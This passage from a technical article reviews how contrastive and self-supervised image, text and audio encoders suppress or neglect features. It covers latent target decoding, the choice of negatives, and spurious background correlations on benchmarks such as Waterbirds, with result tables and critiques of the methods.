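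Some of this sensitivity comes from CLIP's original training on short captions. Lavoie and colleagues found that even putting "This is a photo." in front of a caption hurt models that had never seen long captions. Their remedy, like colour distortion, randomly alters the training inputs. They removed the summary, picked some of the other sentences at random and added padding in front, which improved retrieval and made the model less sensitive to sentence order.

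*SuperCLIP* (2025) describes a more general weakness in models like CLIP, which often miss an object's attributes, position or actions even when the caption mentions them. It proposes adding a classification task based on the caption's words, which rewards the encoder for each word as well as for finding the right match.

Ordinary captions can therefore contain shortcuts, but few are as reliable as a unique number in every pair. The fall to zero shows how far suppression can go when such a number is available, but not how much a model loses on typical captions.

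### Latent target decoding

Bleeker and colleagues tested two remedies on the planted identifiers. One was latent target decoding (LTD), which Bleeker, Yates and de Rijke introduced in *Reducing Predictive Feature Suppression in Resource-Constrained Contrastive Image-Caption Retrieval* (2022). LTD trains the caption encoder so that a small network can recover the caption's meaning from its embedding, whether or not that meaning helps to reject the negatives in the batch.

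Recovering the exact words would be the obvious test, but a decoder that writes a sentence word by word can guess much of it from the words so far. It could then largely ignore the embedding. LTD instead uses Sentence-BERT, an existing language model that turns a sentence into a vector $y$ representing its meaning. A decoder with three layers receives the caption's embedding and outputs an estimate $\tilde y$ of the whole vector at once. The reconstruction loss is one minus the cosine similarity:

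$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = 1 - \frac{\tilde y^\top y}{\lVert \tilde y\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}.$$

This requirement applies directly only to the caption encoder. It also affects the image encoder, whose embeddings still have to match the caption embeddings, which now contain more of the description.

One can add $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ to the contrastive loss with a fixed weight, or treat it as a constraint that must stay below some bound $\eta$. The constrained version solves

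$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \min_{\text{weights}}\ \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + \lambda\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}}{\eta} - 1\right).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ grows while the reconstruction loss is above $\eta$, putting more weight on reconstruction. Once the loss is below $\eta$, $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero and training focuses on matching.

Bleeker, Yates and de Rijke first tried this on ordinary captions, with a small model and batches of 128. The table shows how often its first result was correct:

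| Training | Flickr30k, find the caption | Flickr30k, find the photo | MS-COCO, find the caption | MS-COCO, find the photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 47.4% | 33.9% | 33.7% | 24.2% |
| With word-by-word decoding, fixed weight | 45.7% | 33.7% | 32.7% | 24.2% |
| With LTD, fixed weight | 46.1% | 34.0% | 34.2% | 25.0% |
| With LTD, constraint | 49.6% | 36.7% | 36.0% | 26.2% |

The constrained version gained two to three points, while the others barely differed from plain InfoNCE. The researchers take the gain as a sign of less suppression, but some of it may instead come from Sentence-BERT, which was trained on far more text than the small model. On MS-COCO, the contrastive loss was almost the same throughout training with and without LTD, even though retrieval differed, so the improvement wouldn't have been visible from the training loss alone.

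### Two remedies on the same identifiers

The other remedy was implicit feature modification (IFM), which adds a margin to the contrastive loss. The next table gives recall sums after training with identifiers and testing without them. The percentages show how much of the damage each remedy undid, measured against runs with plain InfoNCE:

| Model and dataset | LTD | Loss undone | IFM | Loss undone |
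|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 463.6 | 26% | 495.2 | 55% |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 223.4 | 25% | 235.5 | 26% |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 274.6 | 67% | 3.2 | 0% |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 71.3 | 19% | 0.7 | 0% |

Neither method restored the scores of models trained on ordinary pairs. IFM did best with CLIP on Flickr30k but did not help VSE++ at any of the five strengths Bleeker and colleagues tried. A possible reason, based on the gradient analysis of margins, is that a margin strengthens the usual update for a given anchor without changing its direction. This may help CLIP preserve features it already has, whereas VSE++ starts without them and can match every pair as soon as it detects the digits.

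LTD gives the caption encoder a reason to represent the scene whatever the negatives are, so it can help a model trained from scratch. The best bounds for VSE++ were much stricter with identifiers than without (0.05 instead of 0.2 on Flickr30k, and 0.01 instead of 0.1 on MS-COCO). In the earlier study on MS-COCO, the model couldn't even reach 0.05. If the same was true here, $\lambda$ kept growing and the pressure to reconstruct never eased. The image encoder can still match every pair by the number alone, which may be why the recovery was only partial.

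### An audio model that stopped recognising emotion

Both remedies change the loss. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, which Abdul Basit Tonmoy published in August 2026, changes the training data instead. Its model adds an audio encoder to a frozen image-text model with two billion parameters and learns to match sound clips with captions.

Tonmoy added a large set of recorded speech, much of it single spoken words, to the training data. The model's accuracy at recognising 35 spoken keywords then rose from 13.3% to 89.4%, but its accuracy at recognising a speaker's emotion fell from 34.8% to 21.1%. It did both tasks without further training, by comparing a clip's embedding with the embeddings of the class names.

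To find out why, Tonmoy fine-tuned this model on two collections. In CREMA-D, 91 actors speak the same twelve sentences in six emotions, so the words barely help match a clip to its caption. The other collection had 29,428 clips to CREMA-D's 7,442, and every caption named an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter. But these captions also described the scene, as in "a man yelling and ducks in the background", and the ducks are enough to identify the right clip. With the same number of passes through the data, fine-tuning on CREMA-D raised emotion accuracy to 50.8%, while fine-tuning on the larger collection left it at 21.0%.

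CREMA-D had an advantage, because the emotion test also uses actors speaking fixed sentences. Tonmoy therefore ran two further experiments on the larger collection without changing the audio. In one, each batch contained clips with similar scenes. In the other, he replaced the 25,392 different captions with just 16, such as "Speech with an angry tone, spoken by a person":

| Fine-tuning on the larger collection | Emotion | Keywords |
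|---|---|---|
| Random batches, control for grouping | 23.1% | 92.6% |
| Batches grouped by scene | 22.2% | 93.1% |
| Original captions, control for relabelling | 22.1% | 93.0% |
| 16 emotion captions | 31.0% | 90.3% |

The relabelling result is an average of three runs, each of which beat all three control runs. On a second test, with improvised speech, the gain was only about two points, from 20.4% to 22.3%.

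Tonmoy concludes that a contrastive model learns an attribute only if it can't tell the negatives apart without that attribute. Tonmoy first states this as a claim about batches, but regrouping the batches had no effect. Grouping raised the average similarity of captions within a batch only from 0.65 to 0.71, so small differences in the scene were probably still enough to tell the negatives apart. In the multistage experiments on CIFAR-MNIST, an encoder also switched from the digit to the object only after several rounds of splitting the data.

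Tonmoy attributes the success of relabelling to identical captions, since nearly every clip then had a negative with the same text. The gradient of InfoNCE suggests a different explanation. The text embeddings are frozen, so only the audio embedding can move. A negative with the anchor's caption pushes the audio embedding away from the same point that the positive pulls it towards, and the two cancel. The update therefore comes only from negatives with different captions, and after relabelling those captions differ only in emotion. Relabelling the clips with 16 types of scene would test this, because it would create about as many identical captions but, on this account, wouldn't teach the model emotion.

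Tonmoy acknowledges that replacing the captions also makes the task close to training an emotion classifier. He replies that the original captions already named the emotion, and that this had no effect until the emotion was needed for matching.

### Which captions count as negatives

All of these audio runs used a contrastive loss, yet whether the model learned emotion depended on which captions served as negatives. Much of the neglect is therefore due to the choice of negatives rather than the loss formula. InfoNCE rewards whatever separates the positive from the negatives, and the dataset determines what that is. Adding more examples of a neglected attribute won't help if the model can still tell the examples apart by something else.

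Negatives can also create a shortcut when they fit the image. In a hospital's archive, several reports may describe the same findings in different words, and each of them would fit the same scan. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) analyzes a model that has learned the findings and gives all $m$ fitting reports the same probability, $1/m$. Standard training still counts only one report as correct, so it keeps raising that report's score with a strength proportional to $1 - 1/m$. With four fitting reports, that is three quarters of the maximum strength.

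The findings no longer distinguish these reports, so the model can distinguish them only by incidental details, such as sentence order or a label printed on the scan. The model may then get worse at classifying scans while its training loss continues to fall. The problem disappears if the loss treats all reports that fit the scan as equally correct, because the gradient towards such details is then zero.

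Better negatives would not have helped VSE++, however. Each photograph in that experiment had its own number, which no other photograph's caption shared, so the model could reject any negative caption by the digits alone.

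## Correlated attributes in natural images

In real photographs, an easy feature often appears together with the one a later task needs, as pasture does with cows. A classifier that relies on the easy feature fails on images where the two don't appear together. Waterbirds, the standard benchmark for this problem, consists of cut-out photographs of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) lists the 4,795 training images by group: 3,486 landbirds on land, 1,069 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images but wrong on every image in the two smallest groups. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

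### SimSiam on four datasets

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, studied how such correlations affect self-supervised encoders. For an earlier workshop version, *Exploring Spurious Learning in Self-Supervised Representations*, they trained ResNet-18 encoders with SimSiam, which has no negatives and, like BYOL, predicts one view's embedding from the other's. They used four datasets, each with a spurious attribute that usually matches the class:

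- In Coloured MNIST, the colour of a digit goes with its class.
- In Spurious CIFAR-10, the colour of lines drawn on the image goes with the object.
- In Waterbirds, the background goes with the type of bird.
- In MetaShift, which has unedited photographs of cats and dogs, an indoor or outdoor setting goes with the animal.

They froze each encoder and trained a linear probe on data in which the groups were equally large, so the probe itself had no reason to use the spurious attribute. They also repeated the self-supervised training on balanced data, either by discarding images from the larger groups or by repeating images from the smaller ones:

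| Dataset | Average | Worst group | Worst group, images discarded | Worst group, images repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 83.7% | 37.6% | 35.2% | 43.7% |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 60.3% | 36.2% | 28.8% | 9.3% |
| MetaShift | 66.6% | 27.6% | 0.0% | 24.2% |
| Waterbirds | 56.2% | 48.0% | 50.5% | 46.7% |

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is smallest on Waterbirds, but only because the probe did badly on every group. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. A probe trained on the same embeddings to predict the background reached 87.4%.

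### Crops that hide the bird

Hamidieh and colleagues show that common augmentations can make an encoder invariant to the feature a later task needs, and they use a small calculation with two features to illustrate how this can happen.

Let the bird type and the background each be $1$ or $-1$, equally often, and let $\rho$ be the average of their product. If they match in 95% of images, as in Waterbirds, $\rho = 0.9$. A random crop shows the bird with probability $c$ and the background with probability $d$. A crop without the bird looks equally like either type. In a positive pair, the product of the two views' bird readings then averages $c^2$, the product of their background readings averages $d^2$, and the product of one view's bird reading and the other's background reading averages $\rho cd$.

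With the spectral contrastive loss and unlimited data, an output whose values in the two views have correlation $\lambda$ can lower the loss by at most $\lambda^2$. The two best uncorrelated outputs that an encoder can form by adding up the two readings have the values of $\lambda$ that solve

$$(c^2-\lambda)(d^2-\lambda) = \rho^2c^2d^2(1-\lambda)^2 .$$

| Crops showing the bird | Crops showing the background | Images where the two match | Gain from first output | Gain from second output |
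|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 90% | 50% | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| 60% | 90% | 95% | 0.68 | 0.008 |

The correlation between bird type and background does no harm when every crop shows both. When crops often hide the bird but the two features are independent, learning the bird type still brings a modest gain. When crops often hide the bird and the features are correlated, that gain nearly disappears. The first output is then the background reading plus 0.18 times the bird reading, so its sign depends only on the background. If crops hid the background more often than the bird, the roles of the two features would be reversed, which is why colour distortion works against colour shortcuts.

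Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found a similar effect in ordinary photographs. They traced the similarity of two embeddings back to pairs of regions in the two images. On ImageNet's fish classes, the similarities came from people in the pictures and hardly at all from the fish. This was true of both SimCLR and Barlow Twins, a method without negatives that matches views while keeping the outputs uncorrelated. They attribute the effect to cropping, since a person in the middle of a photograph appears in most crops and is enough to match them.

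They then restricted the test to fish photographs that contained people and rebalanced the classes, so that the presence of a person no longer helped predict the class. SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6%, while that of Barlow Twins, which uses no negatives, fell further, from 83.1% to 75.6%. The accuracy of a network trained with labels generally varied less across such tests, so the difficulty of the restricted photographs probably doesn't fully explain these drops.

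### Why balancing the data did not help

Balancing the data before SimSiam training raised worst-group accuracy in only two of the eight comparisons above. The background is still useful for matching views after balancing. In the calculation, the gain for learning the bird type rises from 0.008 to 0.13 with balancing, but the gain for learning the background is still 0.66. An encoder with few outputs, or one that learns the feature with the largest gain first, would still favour the background.

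The small groups also make the dataset hard to balance in practice. Cutting every Waterbirds group to the size of the smallest leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. Repeating images instead means showing each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land about 62 times, which adds no new birds and makes it easy for the network to memorise the existing ones.

In supervised learning, balancing the data removes the reason to use the background, and it can work even after the encoder is trained. The workshop paper cites earlier findings that networks trained with labels on unbalanced data usually represent the wanted feature well enough that only the last layer needs retraining on balanced data. The SimSiam probes were also trained on balanced data, but they still failed on the worst groups.

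This contrast may partly reflect the amount of training data. The supervised encoders in such studies usually start from ImageNet training, as the ResNet-50 of Holstege and colleagues did, while the SimSiam encoders learned from the benchmark images. A few thousand images may be too few for an encoder to learn the features of birds without labels, regardless of the backgrounds.

### Pruning the last layers to make a second view

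An ordinary augmentation can't replace the background unless a program first separates it from the bird. Hamidieh and colleagues instead alter the encoder. Their method, LateTVG (late-layer transformation-based view generation), works as follows with SimSiam:

1. A program makes two augmented views of an image in the usual way.
2. It copies the current encoder and prunes the copy, setting the smallest weights in the last few layers to zero.
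3. The intact encoder embeds one view and the pruned copy embeds the other.
4. Training changes the intact encoder so that a small network can predict the pruned copy's embedding from its own. No gradient passes through the pruned copy.

The two embeddings now differ by whatever the pruned weights contributed, as well as by the augmentations. To match them, the encoder has to rely on features that remain after pruning. This helps only if the pruned weights mainly encode the spurious attribute.

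The researchers based that assumption on one ResNet-18 trained on Coloured MNIST. They estimated the mutual information between each layer's output and the digit's colour. The estimate fell in the middle layers and rose again in the last ones, while information about the class was present throughout. These estimates look unreliable. The workshop paper reports 0.00005 for the information about colour in the finished encoder, yet a linear probe identified the colour 85.9% of the time. For two equally common colours, that accuracy requires at least 0.4 bits. After pruning, the estimate rose to about 0.9, although the probe's accuracy on colour fell slightly.

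The gains in the final accuracies don't depend on those estimates. The table gives, for each dataset, the pruned version with the best worst-group accuracy under a linear probe:

| Dataset | Average, SimSiam | Worst group, SimSiam | Average, LateTVG | Worst group, LateTVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 83.7% | 37.6% | 81.6% | 50.0% |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 60.4% | 36.2% | 66.9% | 45.8% |
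| Waterbirds | 56.2% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 52.3% |
| MetaShift | 66.6% | 27.7% | 65.0% | 20.3% |

LateTVG needs no labels during training, but the researchers chose the layers and the amount of pruning by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires labels for both the class and the spurious attribute. The pruned encoders' worst-group scores on Spurious CIFAR-10 are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests that the worst group has only 48 test images. If so, the gain of 9.6 points amounts to about five images, and the new score alone has a standard error of around seven points.

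On Waterbirds, LateTVG removed little of the information about the background. A probe still predicted the background correctly 86.5% of the time after pruning, down from 87.5%. On both Waterbirds and Coloured MNIST, nearest-neighbour classification in the embedding was slightly worse for the worst group than before pruning.

LateTVG made results worse on MetaShift, the only dataset of unedited photographs. The researchers suspect that the spurious attribute, an indoor or outdoor setting, is harder to recognise there than a cat or a dog, and so isn't the easy feature that LateTVG is meant to suppress. Probe accuracy is consistent with this, at 65.0% for the setting and 66.6% for the animal.

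### Information that a probe fails to read

A poor worst-group score can come from the probe as well as from the encoder. The workshop paper tests CLIP on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and most blond people are women. A probe trained on the original data scored 89.7% on average and 17.0% on the worst group. After the researchers balanced the probe's training data, the scores were 88.8% and 81.1%. Both probes used the same embeddings, so CLIP had already represented hair colour in the worst group.

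Balancing shrinks the probe's training set. If the balanced Waterbirds set came from the standard training images, it had 224 images, while a ResNet-18 embedding has 512 dimensions. A linear classifier can usually fit any labelling of so few points perfectly, and it may do so using chance patterns that fail on new images. The low SimSiam scores on Waterbirds therefore don't prove that the encoder had lost information about the bird.

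Holstege and colleagues explain that a probe trained on unbalanced data favours high-variance directions because it tends towards small weights. The minimum-norm encoders in Xue and colleagues' theory have a similar tendency. If the background varies more than the bird in the embedding, the probe uses the background and fits the exceptions with whatever other directions work.

Whitening the embedding before fitting the probe removes this preference. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points for a ResNet-50 fine-tuned with labels. Whitening only rotates and rescales the embedding, so it can't add information about the birds and must have improved accuracy entirely by making existing information easier to use. Whitening made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a text dataset where the spurious attribute is the presence of words such as "not", perhaps because that attribute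 isn't a high-variance feature.

Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization*, apply a similar idea during self-supervised training. They found that encoders come to rely on a few dominant directions early in training, so they add a regularization term that encourages equal variance across directions. The term improved robustness both with negatives (SimCLR) and without them (SimSiam).

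### DINO and SigLIP encoders on the same benchmarks

Large pretrained encoders do far better on Waterbirds than SimSiam did. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *$A^2$*, tested frozen DINOv2 encoders, the generation before DINOv3, with an ordinary linear probe and with one trained on balanced groups. They also used Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of dogs whose backgrounds change between training and testing. These are the worst-group accuracies:

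| Encoder | Waterbirds, ordinary probe | Waterbirds, balanced probe | Spawrious, ordinary probe | Spawrious, balanced probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 21 million parameters | 72.7% | 90.4% | 25.0% | 49.9% |
| Giant, 1.1 billion parameters | 92.8% | 96.4% | 52.4% | 73.9% |

On Waterbirds, a balanced probe removes most of the small encoder's disadvantage, so the encoder had represented the birds, but the ordinary probe made little use of that information. On the harder version of Spawrious shown here, balancing helps but leaves a large gap between the encoders.

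Rammohan and colleagues also measured where the networks' attention fell. In the smallest DINOv3 model, 76.7% of the last layer's attention on Waterbirds lay inside the box around the bird, compared with 57.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model. However, attention is a poor guide to what an embedding contains, because it also became less focused as DINOv2 models grew, while their worst-group accuracy improved. Training with labels does not guarantee attention to the object either. A supervised network with the same architecture and training images as the small original DINO model located objects poorly.

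The researchers' own method uses a small model's attention to choose crops around the main object and a large model to embed them. On Spawrious, it raised the giant encoder's worst-group accuracy with an ordinary probe from 52.4% to 64.6%.

Encoders trained on captions have more trouble with backgrounds. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, classified Waterbirds images by comparing them with descriptions of the two classes. SigLIP 2 scored 72.4% on average and 50.9% on the worst group, almost the same as CLIP's 74.5% and 51.3%. Neither model was trained on Waterbirds, so the correlation in its training set can't have caused these errors.

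Zaazou and Thomas suggest that these encoders store the object and the background as a sum. They compared the embedding of a composite picture with the sum of the embeddings of its two parts, and found a similarity of 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.66 for DINOv2. But an encoder could also score high while ignoring the background completely. Its score would be $\sqrt{(1+t)/2}$, where $t$ is the similarity between the object alone and the background alone. With $t = 0.66$, that is also 0.91.

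Their remedy is to make the background useless for matching by pasting an object onto many random backgrounds, averaging the embeddings, and training the encoder to produce that average whenever the object appears on a new background. Linear probes on these encoders exceeded 90% accuracy on the worst group, even when every bird in the probe's training set had its usual background.

A contrastive loss can be used in the same way. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes training a ResNet-50 on positive pairs with randomised backgrounds before training it with labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, compared with 89.6% when the researchers used the generated images only in the supervised stage. The 89.6% model had no contrastive pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came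 from changing the backgrounds during pretraining.
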